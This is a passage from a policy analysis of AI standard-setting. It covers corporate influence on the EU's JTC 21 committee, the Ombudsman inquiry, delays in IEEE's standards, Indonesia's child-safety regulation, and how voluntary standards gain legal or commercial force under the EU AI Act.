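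The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledged that industry was in the majority on the committee and put the number of registered experts at more than 200. A year later, the Commission cited a survey of the same committee's members in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half. The survey results are available only on an internal platform.

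The two counts could both be roughly right if self-employed consultants described themselves as independents in the survey. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped 24 consultants with industry, and without them the corporate share falls from 55 to 38 per cent. Consultants don't have to reveal who pays them, so outsiders can't tell which grouping is fairer. The LinkedIn method probably also overrepresents people who advertise their committee work, which consultants have good reason to do.

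Headcount is a poor measure of influence. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. A delegation leader must present the position agreed by the national committee, but can influence that position beforehand and choose how forcefully to argue for it.

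Time is the largest barrier to taking part. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted well-paid company experts who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. National bodies charge membership fees, and experts usually pay for their own travel. IEEE is cheaper to join because most of its working groups are open to anyone, but voting in a ballot requires Standards Association membership or a fee.

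The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests in standards work. According to the European Commission, their average annual grants for all standards work, not just on AI, range from €366,000 for the trade union confederation ETUC to €1.65 million for the small-business organisation. None of the four can vote, but they hold some influential posts. The small-business organisation leads the JTC 21 working group responsible for risk management and quality management, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness.

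Countries outside Europe and North America often participate only nominally. ISO and IEC's AI committee has 45 participating countries and 25 observers, a broad membership for such a committee, but Roberts and Ziosi report that members from the Global South send smaller delegations and often abstain.

Readers also face costs. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that completed standards can cost hundreds of pounds and refer to other standards that also have to be bought. IEEE offers much of the 7000 series free, including IEEE 7000, while ISO sells its own edition of the same text. Sales help fund standards work, so a body that gave everything away would need other funding, perhaps from the companies that already have the most influence.

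### The complaint about JTC 21

The membership of JTC 21 matters more than that of most committees because the European Commission asked the committee to write harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act. Companies that follow such standards are presumed to comply with the parts of the law the standards cover.

In ISO/IEC 42001, "risk" means risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company using the ISO/IEC definition to assess hiring software could treat discrimination mainly as a danger to its reputation. An expert who worked on both the international and European committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that the definition would have let companies weigh people's rights against profit, and that nobody had challenged it internationally until the issue arose in Europe.

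On 16 July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It could not complain about CEN and CENELEC directly because they are private organisations, so it argued that the Commission had failed to supervise them properly. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, consultants' clients, and the minutes and working documents of meetings. It also wanted a better balance of interests, under rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

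The complaint relied on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In the first case, the builder James Elliott Construction sued the supplier of crushed stone for a youth centre in Dublin after the building cracked. The dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for that kind of stone. In October 2016, the court ruled that it had the power to interpret the standard, because a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. The court also expected the Commission to monitor the standards bodies' work in detail.

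In the other case, two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing copyright. In March 2024 the court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, since people should have free access to the law.

Corporate Europe Observatory argued that if harmonised standards are law, the openness expected of lawmaking should apply to the people who write them. Neither ruling goes that far, because both concerned finished standards.

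### The inquiry and its outcome

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she found it hard to reconcile the case law with the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. She also asked to inspect a list of JTC 21's members and their employers.

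The European Commission replied on 12 February 2026. It accepted that it had to monitor the process and review the results, but maintained that the standards bodies were responsible for the technical content. Seven of its officials observed JTC 21's work without voting or drafting. About a dozen officials had reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025 and found problems, including with how detailed the requirements were.

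The Commission argued that the Public.Resource.Org ruling does not cover drafts or minutes, because a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites the finished standard. It also argued that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The Commission had no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert.

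This is a reasonable reading of the ruling, but it means the public gains the right to read a standard only after the committee has made the important choices. The public enquiry helps because anyone can comment on a draft, but readers cannot tell whether a lenient clause came from a university or from a company that would benefit from it. The Commission's reply also implies that it could not check the balance of interests from its own records.

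CEN and CENELEC defended their procedures in an annex to the reply. They wrote that every European standard goes through a public enquiry and a formal vote by national members, and that they had done more than usual to inform the public about AI standards. They had set up a website, a LinkedIn group and the inclusiveness newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. Their code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who said what without consent, except where the official minutes record it. Such rules can make people more willing to compromise, but they also protect companies from having to defend their positions in public.

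The Commission added that companies have knowledge the committees need and are the main users of the standards. It objected to applying the rules for expert groups, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, because these would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a good argument against excluding companies but a weak one against disclosure, since a committee could require consultants to name their clients and still let them take part.

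In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), European Ombudsman Anjinho noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest might also justify releasing minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal powers the Commission could use to demand more openness.

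The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them and was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to use the means it had to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions.

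The Ombudsman cleared the Commission of misconduct but did not settle whether companies have too much influence over JTC 21. She cannot compel the Commission to follow her suggestions, and she has no authority over CEN and CENELEC. Unless CEN and CENELEC change their rules, outsiders will still have to use LinkedIn profiles to work out who sits on the committee.

### Years to write a standard

Many of the IEEE 7000 projects took longer than the four years that IEEE normally allows.

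| Standard | Project began | Published | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **IEEE 7010** (well-being) | 2017 | 2020 | 3 years |
| **IEEE 7000** (ethical design process) | 2016 | 2021 | 5 years |
| **IEEE 7001** (transparency) | 2016 | 2022 | 5 years |
| **IEEE 7009** (fail-safe design) | 2017 | 2024 | 7 years |
| **IEEE 7003** (algorithmic bias) | 2017 | 2025 | 8 years |

P7011, the unfinished project on news sources, was already under way by January 2019.

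AI developers release new models faster than standards bodies finish standards. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, less than four months later. When ChatGPT came out, the working group on bias had already spent more than five years on its standard, and it needed about two more to finish. ISO's normal schedules are shorter, at 18, 24 or 36 months, but several generations of models can still appear before a standard is finished.

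Much of the delay comes from seeking consensus. ETUC reported in September 2025 that a JTC 21 draft on risk management had received more than 1,300 comments and another on quality management more than 1,100. Discussing 1,300 comments for five minutes each would take about 108 hours. The quality-management project had started more than a year late because of a dispute over whether to use ISO/IEC 42001, and JTC 21 has missed its deadlines for the AI Act.

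Wider participation can add to the delay. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees complained that newcomers who could not attend regularly would reopen questions on which the group had nearly agreed. A committee of twenty full-time company experts would probably finish sooner, but its standard would be harder to defend as a fair compromise. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources suspected that large companies sometimes welcomed delay because it kept the work at the international level, where they had more influence.

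### Which questions suit a standards body

Roberts and Ziosi argue that standards bodies should not try to keep up with the newest models. They distinguish "trailing-edge" problems, which experts understand fairly well, from "leading-edge" problems, where the methods are still changing. They think the established bodies should write high-level standards for trailing-edge problems, mainly on processes and management, and leave detailed technical specifications for leading-edge problems to faster institutions.

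They use bias to illustrate the difference. Researchers have well-tested ways to measure and reduce bias in software that sorts people into groups, such as comparing selection rates in hiring software. A language model can write a reference, summarise a CV or advise a manager, and the wording of any of these may be biased. There is no single rate to compare, and an update to the model can change the results.

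Under this division of labour, an ISO standard could require a developer to test a language model for bias, record the results and act on them. The tests could come from a government AI safety institute or from MLCommons, an engineering consortium that publishes benchmarks. Either could replace its tests as models change, without a new vote on the standard each time. MLCommons already has a formal link to ISO and IEC's AI committee, but Roberts and Ziosi found that the safety institutes' links with standards bodies appeared weak.

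They also considered replacing the older bodies, as happened with the internet, whose main standards came from the newer Internet Engineering Task Force. But internet companies needed common standards for the same reason as makers of Wi-Fi equipment. AI companies don't have that reason, so they have less incentive to write strict rules unless someone pressures them. The older bodies can apply that pressure because governments already rely on them and certifiers use their standards.

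ISO and IEC have fast-track procedures, but Roberts and Ziosi warn that the reduced scrutiny makes it easier for companies to control the result.

Their proposal is sensible about timing but doesn't solve the problem of legitimacy. The tests often determine how strict a standard is in practice. If a standard requires "adequate" testing for bias and an industry consortium writes the test, the consortium decides what most developers will treat as adequate. Some of the companies that matter most are also missing from the older bodies. Interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent from formal standards work and said such companies preferred more agile institutions. Partnering with those institutions would bring in their expertise, but it would also move important decisions to places where civil society may have even less say.

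### The Code of Practice and developers' proposals

For general-purpose models, the EU has used a faster substitute for a standard. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers transparency, copyright and safety. Independent experts wrote it, with chairs including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. The first draft appeared in November 2024 and the final text about eight months later, on 10 July 2025, just before the AI Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August.

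Signing the code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents EU member states, accept the code as an adequate way for developers to demonstrate compliance. A developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it obeys the law. According to ETUC, signing reduces paperwork and gives developers more legal certainty, and major developers began endorsing the code soon after its release. The AI Act allows developers to rely on the code until harmonised standards for general-purpose models exist.

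The process was more open than a standards committee in some respects. Nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest, and the chairs' names and the drafts were public. But model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, which other participants could not attend. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reports that the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accused large technology companies of using structural advantages to weaken the code. Writing rules outside a standards body saved time but did not avoid the dispute over corporate influence.

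Developers have also begun to propose their own limits. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise those limits over time. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

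The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers meaning better prediction. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, which falls to 5 if the probability rises to one in five. Perplexity is attractive as a shared limit because companies could calculate it quickly and compare models on the same text.

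Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. A company could then make its model better at carrying out tasks without improving its perplexity, and so stay within the limit.

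Anthropic answered in four days, while a standards committee can take months to work through comments on one draft. But two companies exchanging proposals have no balloting group, no public enquiry and no obligation to answer anyone else's objections. They would have to decide who chooses the test text, who sets the limits and who checks the results to turn the idea into an enforceable agreement.

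## How a voluntary standard comes to have force

Nobody can force a company to follow IEEE's standards, and the same would be true of an agreement between AI companies to limit their models' abilities. Companies still follow many rules of this kind, usually because someone else, such as a customer, an insurer or a court, makes it expensive not to.

### Why companies follow rules they could ignore

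The simplest reason to follow a voluntary standard is coordination. Companies follow the Wi-Fi standard so that their devices work with other companies' devices. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argue that private rule-making has winners and losers. A company whose existing design becomes the standard changes nothing, while its rivals pay to redesign their products because losing the market would cost more. Ethics standards rarely create this pressure, since products work without them.

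Companies also follow voluntary standards to ease trade and improve their reputations. Johnson and Bowman (2021), in *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions Available for the Global Governance*, argue that both benefits come mainly from global standards, since conflicting national ones complicate trade. The reputational benefit also depends on customers being able to tell who complies, and few can find out whether a company kept a proper Value Register. A company has a stronger reason to comply when a large customer refuses to buy without proof of compliance.

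Companies may also adopt a rule to prevent a stricter one. *Soft law 2.0* gives the example of video game publishers, who created a rating system to keep the government out of their industry. This motive is weakened because a company can benefit from its rivals' compliance without complying itself. Suppose ten companies each face a 60 per cent chance of a law that would cost them $1 million. Each company that follows a voluntary standard spends $100,000 and lowers the chance of the law by 4 percentage points. If all ten comply, the chance falls to 20 per cent, which saves each company $400,000 in expected costs. But one company's own compliance saves it only $40,000, so each would rather leave compliance to the others. The games industry overcame this problem partly because console makers and large shops refused unrated games.

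A company that thinks a law is inevitable has a different reason to act early, because building record-keeping into a new product costs less than adding it later. Following a voluntary standard saves this money only if the standard resembles the eventual law.

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) defines law as hard when it is binding, precise, and backed by a third party with authority to interpret and apply it. Law becomes softer as any of these weakens. EAD is weak on all three. IEEE 7001's requirement for a time-stamped log is precise but not binding. A contract can make the log binding, and a court can then decide whether the maker supplied it. But a contract that requires "appropriate" transparency is still vague.

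### The survey of 634 programmes

Researchers at Arizona State University examined how often the creators of soft law for AI plan for enforcement. They found 634 programmes published by the end of 2019 that met their definition of soft law. They recorded 14 characteristics of each, such as its origin and type, and labelled its text using a set of 93 themes and sub-themes. About 90 per cent of the programmes dated from 2017 to 2019, according to Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, by Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant.

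Governments created 36 per cent of the soft law programmes, so soft law includes more than industry self-regulation. Alliances of governments, companies and non-profits created another 21 per cent, and alliances of companies and non-profits 12 per cent. Governments acting alone created about half of the European programmes but only a quarter of the American ones.

Most programmes were general statements. The researchers counted 344 recommendations or strategies and 158 sets of principles, but only 60 standards and 16 certification or voluntary programmes.

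About 30 per cent of the programmes, roughly 190, publicly mentioned any way of enforcing or implementing them. The threshold was low, since staff training or an internal committee counted as well as checks by an outside body. Gutierrez (2021) explains in *Transitioning From Ideas to Action* that an organisation creates the means of enforcement only after it is convinced that enforcement serves its interests.

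The figure shows that most AI soft law programmes had no enforcement mechanism of their own, but it describes the programmes' texts, not companies' behaviour. For example, a programme could promise an oversight committee that never meets, or a standard with no enforcement clause could become binding because a customer puts it in a contract. The survey also ended before IEEE published any of the 7000 series.

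### Ideas that policymakers borrow

A standard can influence a law that never mentions it. Officials who have to write rules on an unfamiliar subject may start from an existing text, especially if the people who wrote it are available to help. Companies don't have to do anything until the law takes effect, but then even those that have never heard of the standard must comply with the law. Officials may also keep the standard's headings and drop the detail, or prefer another model. A company that followed the original standard gets no formal credit for it under the law.

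This kind of influence is hard to prove. A citation shows that the drafters knew of a document, but not that they would have written something different without it. Better evidence would be distinctive wording with no other likely source, or an account from the drafters.

IEEE says that the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI named EAD as a source in its draft ethics guidelines of December 2018, and that EAD guided the OECD's work.

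The EU claim is plausible, since both drafts of EAD were public by then, and one indirect path can be traced. The expert group's draft had five principles: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and his colleagues had proposed the same principles weeks earlier in *AI4People* (2018), after comparing six sets, one of them from EAD's second draft. Floridi was also a member of the expert group.

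EAD was therefore one of six sources for a document that the group used. Four of the five principles are standard in medical ethics and much older than EAD. The group's final guidelines, published in April 2019, mention IEEE's P7000 series as an example of standards that could help organisations. This citation of the standards projects is no evidence that EAD changed the group's conclusions.

The evidence that EAD influenced the OECD is weaker. The preamble to the OECD's recommendation on AI, adopted in May 2019, acknowledges work in "non-governmental fora" without naming any. The recommendation's principles cover well-being, transparency and accountability, as EAD's do, but so did many other lists of principles from the period. EAD also drew on the OECD's work, recommending its measures of well-being. IEEE's volunteers may well have persuaded people in meetings, but that cannot be confirmed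 from the published recommendation.

The G20 group of large economies is a clearer case. In June 2019 it adopted principles that, as Johnson and Bowman point out, drew substantially on the OECD's, and it acknowledged doing so.

### IEEE 2089 and Indonesia's regulation

IEEE's strongest claim to have shaped a binding law concerns children. IEEE 2089, published in 2021 and not part of the 7000 series, sets out steps companies can follow to make digital services suitable for children. According to *IEEE New Standard for Children*, a page by the Oxford research project KOALA, the IEEE Standards Association developed the standard with the 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights group. A companion standard on checking users' ages online, IEEE 2089.1, followed in 2024.

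Indonesia issued its regulation on 27 March 2025. The Government of Indonesia's *Peraturan Pemerintah Republik Indonesia Nomor 17 Tahun 2025* (2025) applies to online services designed for people under 18 or likely to be used by them. Companies must assess each service for seven kinds of risk, including contact with strangers, addiction and threats to children's data. A high risk of any one kind makes the whole service high-risk. The communications ministry checks the assessment and decides the service's risk level. It can issue warnings, fine companies, suspend services temporarily or cut off access to them. Companies have until March 2027 to adapt.

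In the press release *IEEE Provides Strategic Expertise as Indonesia Adopts First Age-Appropriate Design Regulation* (IEEE Standards Association, 14 May 2025), IEEE announced the "culmination of its collaboration" with Indonesian policymakers. It said that the regulation embeds "key provisions" of IEEE 2089 and 2089.1 and aligns closely with the British and Californian codes on age-appropriate design. IEEE Spectrum, IEEE's own magazine, repeated the claim about key provisions. Neither account identifies which of the regulation's articles came from IEEE.

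The Indonesian government gives a different origin for the regulation. In the official explanatory note, it says it adopted standards and good practice from countries that already had such policies, "especially" the Age-Appropriate Design Code. The note does not identify the country whose code it means, but Kementerian Komunikasi dan Digital's *Sekilas Tentang PP TUNAS*, the communications ministry's guide to the regulation, uses that name for Britain's. The guide also lists similar rules in eight other jurisdictions and describes the drafting, which began in January 2024 and drew 287 comments from 24 stakeholders. Neither the regulation nor the guide mentions IEEE.

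5Rights had reason to give IEEE some credit, since the two had written IEEE 2089 together. 5Rights Foundation's *Indonesia becomes first Global South country to adopt binding regulation* describes two years of the foundation's own workshops, consultations with children and feedback on the text. It credits the British code as the inspiration and does not mention IEEE. In April 2025, before IEEE issued its press release, the trade publication Biometric Update also traced the regulation to the British code.

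The wording supports the government's account. The British code, written by the country's data protection regulator, has fifteen standards, and many of them have close counterparts in the Indonesian text.

| Subject | Indonesian regulation | British code |
|---|---|---|
| **Age groups** | 3–5, 6–9, 10–12, 13–15 and 16–17 | 0–5, 6–9, 10–12, 13–15 and 16–17 |
| **Age checks** | Certainty must match the risk to children's rights; a company that cannot check ages properly must give all users the protections for children's privacy and data | Certainty must match the risk to children's rights, or the company must apply the code to all users |
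| **Parental monitoring** | The child sees a clear signal when a parent is monitoring or tracking them | The same |
| **Privacy settings** | High by default | High by default |
| **Profiling** | Banned, unless the company can show strong reasons why it is in the child's best interests, among other exceptions | Off by default, unless the company has a compelling reason |
| **Accounts** | Children under 16 cannot have accounts on high-risk services | No equivalent |

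The matching age groups and the similar choice on age checks are unlikely to be coincidences, but they do not rule out a contribution from IEEE. 5Rights strongly influenced both IEEE 2089 and the British code, so a provision in both could have reached Indonesia through either one.

IEEE's influence is most likely to appear in the regulation's list of conditions for age checks. Companies must protect users' privacy, secure the data, use it for no other purpose, delete it afterwards and let users challenge a wrong result. IEEE Spectrum describes IEEE 2089.1 as covering privacy, data security and information management in age checks. But ordinary data protection law also requires most of these conditions.

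The evidence therefore supports only part of IEEE's claim. IEEE probably advised the government, and the regulation is consistent with its standards. But the only evidence that the regulation embeds IEEE's provisions is IEEE's own statement, and the drafters credit another source. IEEE and 5Rights both had an interest in emphasising their own roles. IEEE used its press release to promote a certification programme for age verification and to present the Indonesian project as a model for work with other governments.

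Indonesia's most drastic measure so far also draws little on either design code. CMS's *Indonesia* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the government announced it would use the regulation's article on accounts to bar children under 16 from social media and other high-risk platforms. This keeps many children off services, whereas IEEE 2089 is about making services suitable for them.

Following IEEE 2089 gives a company no special legal protection in Indonesia, but the ministry's implementing rules could change that for age checks. Kementerian Komunikasi dan Digital's *Peraturan Menteri Komunikasi dan Digital Republik Indonesia Nomor 9 Tahun 2026* (2026), in a copy marked as a draft, allows the minister to designate age-checking technology as reliable. The minister could use that power to recognise products certified to IEEE 2089.1, although the rules on age checks do not name the standard.

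Legal requirements for parental consent came before the IEEE standard for verifying it. *IEEE developing parental consent standard for online age assurance* (McConvey, 2026) reports that Indonesia has required consent since 2025, but that in September 2026 an IEEE working group was still developing the standard.

### Reference in a law or official guidance

A government can give a voluntary standard legal effect by citing it in law. The law can require compliance, or accept it as one way to meet a broader duty, as the EU does with its presumption of conformity. Under the second approach, a company that doesn't follow the standard has to prove by other means that it meets the duty, which may take more time and legal work.

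A law that cites a specific edition of a standard stays the same when the standards body publishes a new one, so it can require outdated methods for years. A law that cites the latest edition stays current, but it lets a private committee change companies' legal duties without a vote in the legislature. Citing a vague standard in law also does not make its requirements any clearer.

Official guidance can cite standards too. The IEEE Standards Association's *World Children's Day* reports that IEEE 2089 was the basis for a CEN-CENELEC workshop agreement, a document that needs less consensus than a full European standard. The European Commission then cited the agreement in its guidelines on protecting minors under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether platforms obey the law. A platform can use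 another method if it can persuade the Commission that the method works.

### Public procurement

Governments can also impose a standard without passing a law, by requiring their suppliers to follow it. A supplier that doesn't may lose the contract. *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (Gutierrez, The Regulatory Review, 2022) argues that soft law can promote responsible purchasing of AI.

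How much pressure this creates depends on the tender. A company that doesn't comply cannot win if compliance is a condition of bidding, but if compliance only earns points, the company may still win with a lower price. Suppose a city gives up to 60 points for price, with the cheapest bidder getting all 60 and the others proportionally fewer, and another 5 points for following an ethics standard. A bidder that follows the standard can charge about 9 per cent more than the cheapest rival and still tie, if the two are otherwise equal. If following the standard raises its price by 15 per cent, the company would do better to give up the points.

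IEEE 3119, published in 2025, is a process standard intended mainly for government bodies that buy AI and automated decision systems. It covers defining the problem, evaluating vendors and their products, writing the contract and monitoring the system afterwards.

A city that wanted software to detect benefit fraud, for example, would first consider whether it needed AI at all. It would then ask vendors how often their software wrongly flagged honest claimants, set a limit on such errors in the contract, and check the results once the software was in use. This order is sensible because a city that discovers a high error rate after signing may have no right to a remedy.

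But IEEE 3119 is itself voluntary, so it influences vendors only if public bodies adopt it. A small town may have nobody who can judge a vendor's answers. If only one or two companies sell what the town needs, they can refuse its terms. Procurement also has no direct effect on products that governments do not buy, such as companion chatbots.

### Private contracts and insurance

Private customers can also make a voluntary standard binding by writing it into their contracts. *Soft law 2.0* lists influence over suppliers among the tools for implementing a soft law programme. A supermarket chain that buys scheduling software could require the vendor to measure the software's effect on staff under IEEE 7010. If the vendor didn't, the chain could withhold payment, end the contract or claim damages. The vendor might then put similar terms in its contracts with subcontractors, which would extend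 the standard to companies the supermarket has never dealt with.

Contracts mainly protect the people who sign them. The supermarket's staff would usually have no right to enforce the clause, and the chain could waive it in return for a discount. Some buyers also lack the bargaining power to obtain such a clause. The Austrian telemedicine start-up, for example, could not negotiate terms with video-chat providers, and a small company building on a large AI developer's model is in much the same position.

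Insurers have a more direct interest in preventing harm because they pay for it. For this reason, American fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in the 1890s. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, count insurance requirements as a form of soft law. If the makers of a hospital's AI tools didn't follow a standard, an insurer could refuse to cover the tools or charge the hospital more.

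How much an insurer will discount premiums for following a standard depends on how much the standard reduces claims. Suppose a company has a 2 per cent chance each year of a $1 million claim, and following a standard would lower that chance to 1.5 per cent. The insurer's expected payments fall from $20,000 to $15,000 a year, so it has little reason to offer a discount of more than $5,000. If following the standard costs $40,000 a year, the discount alone won't justify the expense.

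Insurers also need evidence that the standard reduces claims. Fire insurers could study many burnt buildings, but a process standard such as IEEE 7000 has no comparable record. Some of the harms it covers, such as doctors losing respect for one another, are unlikely to lead to a claim.

### Evidence of due care

Marchant noted that a person suing a product's maker for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, can point to a standard the maker ignored. Courts often look at what others in the industry do, and a published standard is convenient evidence of that. It can also show that a precaution was practical, even if few companies had taken it. A maker that ignores the standard is therefore more likely to have to pay damages.

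Following a standard helps a defendant but is not a complete defence. In the classic American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm after their crews, who had no working radios, missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still found these owners liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A court could likewise find that an AI standard was too undemanding, even if the whole industry met it.

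The injured person also has to show that the carelessness caused the harm. Suppose the lung-scan tool misses a tumour, and its maker never tested it on images from the brand of scanner the hospital uses. If a standard required that test, and the test would have revealed the problem, the link is fairly clear. It is much weaker if the maker merely failed to hold a stakeholder meeting under IEEE 7000, since the meeting might not have prevented the mistake.

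Many people harmed by AI never get a court ruling. A job applicant wrongly rejected by hiring software may not know that the company used it. Lawsuits are expensive, and a settlement produces no ruling on whether the standard represents reasonable care. The threat of a lawsuit is most credible for products that can cause serious physical injury.

### Professional codes and training

Standards can also influence companies through their employees. A professional society can make a standard part of its members' duties and discipline those who ignore it. Discipline is a serious threat to doctors, who cannot practise if they lose their licence. IEEE can censure, suspend or expel a member who breaks its code of ethics, but an expelled engineer can usually keep writing software, because few countries require a licence for it. IEEE also declined to make EAD a code of conduct.

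People can ignore training without consequence unless employers ask for it. It mainly affects those who want to act well and don't know how. An engineer who has learned to look for indirect stakeholders may do so in every later project, whether or not the company follows IEEE 7000. But the engineer may be too junior to delay a launch, and the standard does not protect them if a manager overrules them.

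Academic journals have had more success. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* gives the example of stem cell research, where scientists have to show that they followed agreed standards before the leading journals will publish their work. Scientists need those publications to get jobs and grants, so a rejection can hurt their careers. AI journals and conferences could set similar conditions, and university researchers would probably accept them. The largest AI companies would be under much less pressure, because they can announce a new model on their own websites and sell access to it the same day.

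## Standards under the European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives a legal advantage to companies that follow harmonised standards, which include none of IEEE's standards. Buyers, insurers and courts each decide for themselves whether other voluntary standards matter.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and places its most detailed duties on providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. Some systems are high-risk because the Act lists their use in Annex III, such as software that ranks job applicants. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that EU safety law already regulates and that needs an outside assessment. A tool that reads lung scans would almost certainly be a medical device of this kind.

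### From legal requirement to presumption

The Act's requirements are broad. For example, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act gives no figure. Many EU product laws have worked this way since the 1980s, with legislators setting the essential requirements and standards bodies supplying the technical detail.

The European Commission starts the process by sending the standards bodies a request that identifies the legal requirements to cover. For the AI Act, it asked for standards in ten areas: risk management, data, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC accepted the request and gave the work to JTC 21, their joint committee on AI. By November 2025 the committee had 40 projects finished or under way, 31 of them meant to become harmonised standards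 (Hennessy and Mügge, *European standardization in flux*, 2026).

Once CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission checks whether it reflects the law, usually with help from outside consultants. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, with an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements. Only a cited standard gives presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must treat a provider that follows it as meeting the requirements it covers.

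The presumption shifts the burden of proof. Suppose a regulator suspects that some hiring software is not accurate enough. If the provider followed a cited standard on accuracy, the regulator has to show that the software breaks the law anyway. Otherwise, the provider has to persuade the regulator that its own method was good enough. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so a provider that follows a standard on logging gets no presumption on accuracy.

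### Complying without a harmonised standard

Harmonised standards remain voluntary. A provider can use IEEE 7003, an ISO/IEC standard or a method of its own, as long as it can show that its system meets the legal requirements.

Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can write common specifications itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, deliver something that doesn't match the request or pay too little attention to fundamental rights. It can do so only if no suitable standard has been cited or is likely to be cited within a reasonable time. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, but a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

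| What the provider follows | Who writes it | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmonised standard**, once cited | CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, at the Commission's request | Presumption of conformity |
| **Common specifications** | The Commission | Presumption of conformity; a provider that departs from them must justify an equivalent solution |
| **Any other standard or method**, including IEEE's | Anyone | None; the provider must prove that it meets the requirements |

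The lack of a standard can also change who checks the system. Providers of most systems on the Annex III list, including hiring software, assess themselves whether or not standards exist. But a provider of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can do so only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise it has to pay a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has approved. The safety laws for some products similarly let a manufacturer assess itself if it follows harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it also applies standards or specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

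### Why IEEE is outside the system

Regulation No 1025/2012 recognises three European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, and only they can write harmonised standards. The Commission therefore cannot send IEEE a request for a harmonised standard or cite IEEE 7003 as one. IEEE is also missing from the regulation's list of international standards bodies, which consists of ISO, IEC and ITU.

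ISO and IEC have a further advantage because their agreements with CEN and CENELEC allow the two European bodies to adopt international standards with or without changes. Hennessy and Mügge counted 82 AI standards that ISO and IEC's AI committee had published or was developing in November 2025. About 20 of them overlapped with JTC 21's programme.

A 2022 amendment to the regulation restricted decisions on requested standards to representatives of national standards bodies. The Commission was mainly concerned about ETSI, where it thought some multinationals had gained too many votes, but IEEE's ballots of individual engineers would not satisfy the rule either.

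IEEE's work can still enter European standards indirectly. This would be easiest for IEEE 7000 because ISO and IEC have already adopted it, and CEN and CENELEC could do the same. For IEEE's other standards, JTC 21 would have to write the ideas into its own standards or, with IEEE's permission, reuse the text. In either case, a provider would gain the presumption of conformity by following the European standard, not IEEE's original.

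### Eight IEEE documents compared with the Act

Soler Garrido and colleagues, researchers at the Commission, thought some of this work was worth using. They compared eight IEEE documents with the AI Act as the Commission proposed it in 2021. Five were standards or draft standards, and three were early sets of criteria from IEEE's certification programme. IEEE supplied the texts, many of them unpublished. Two experts assessed each document separately, using a common questionnaire, and then agreed on a joint review.

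They scored each document from 0 to 1 on the articles it addressed. The score is roughly the share of an article that the document covers, multiplied by the depth of that coverage. A score of 0.56, for example, could mean that a document covered three-quarters of an article at three-quarters of the ideal depth.

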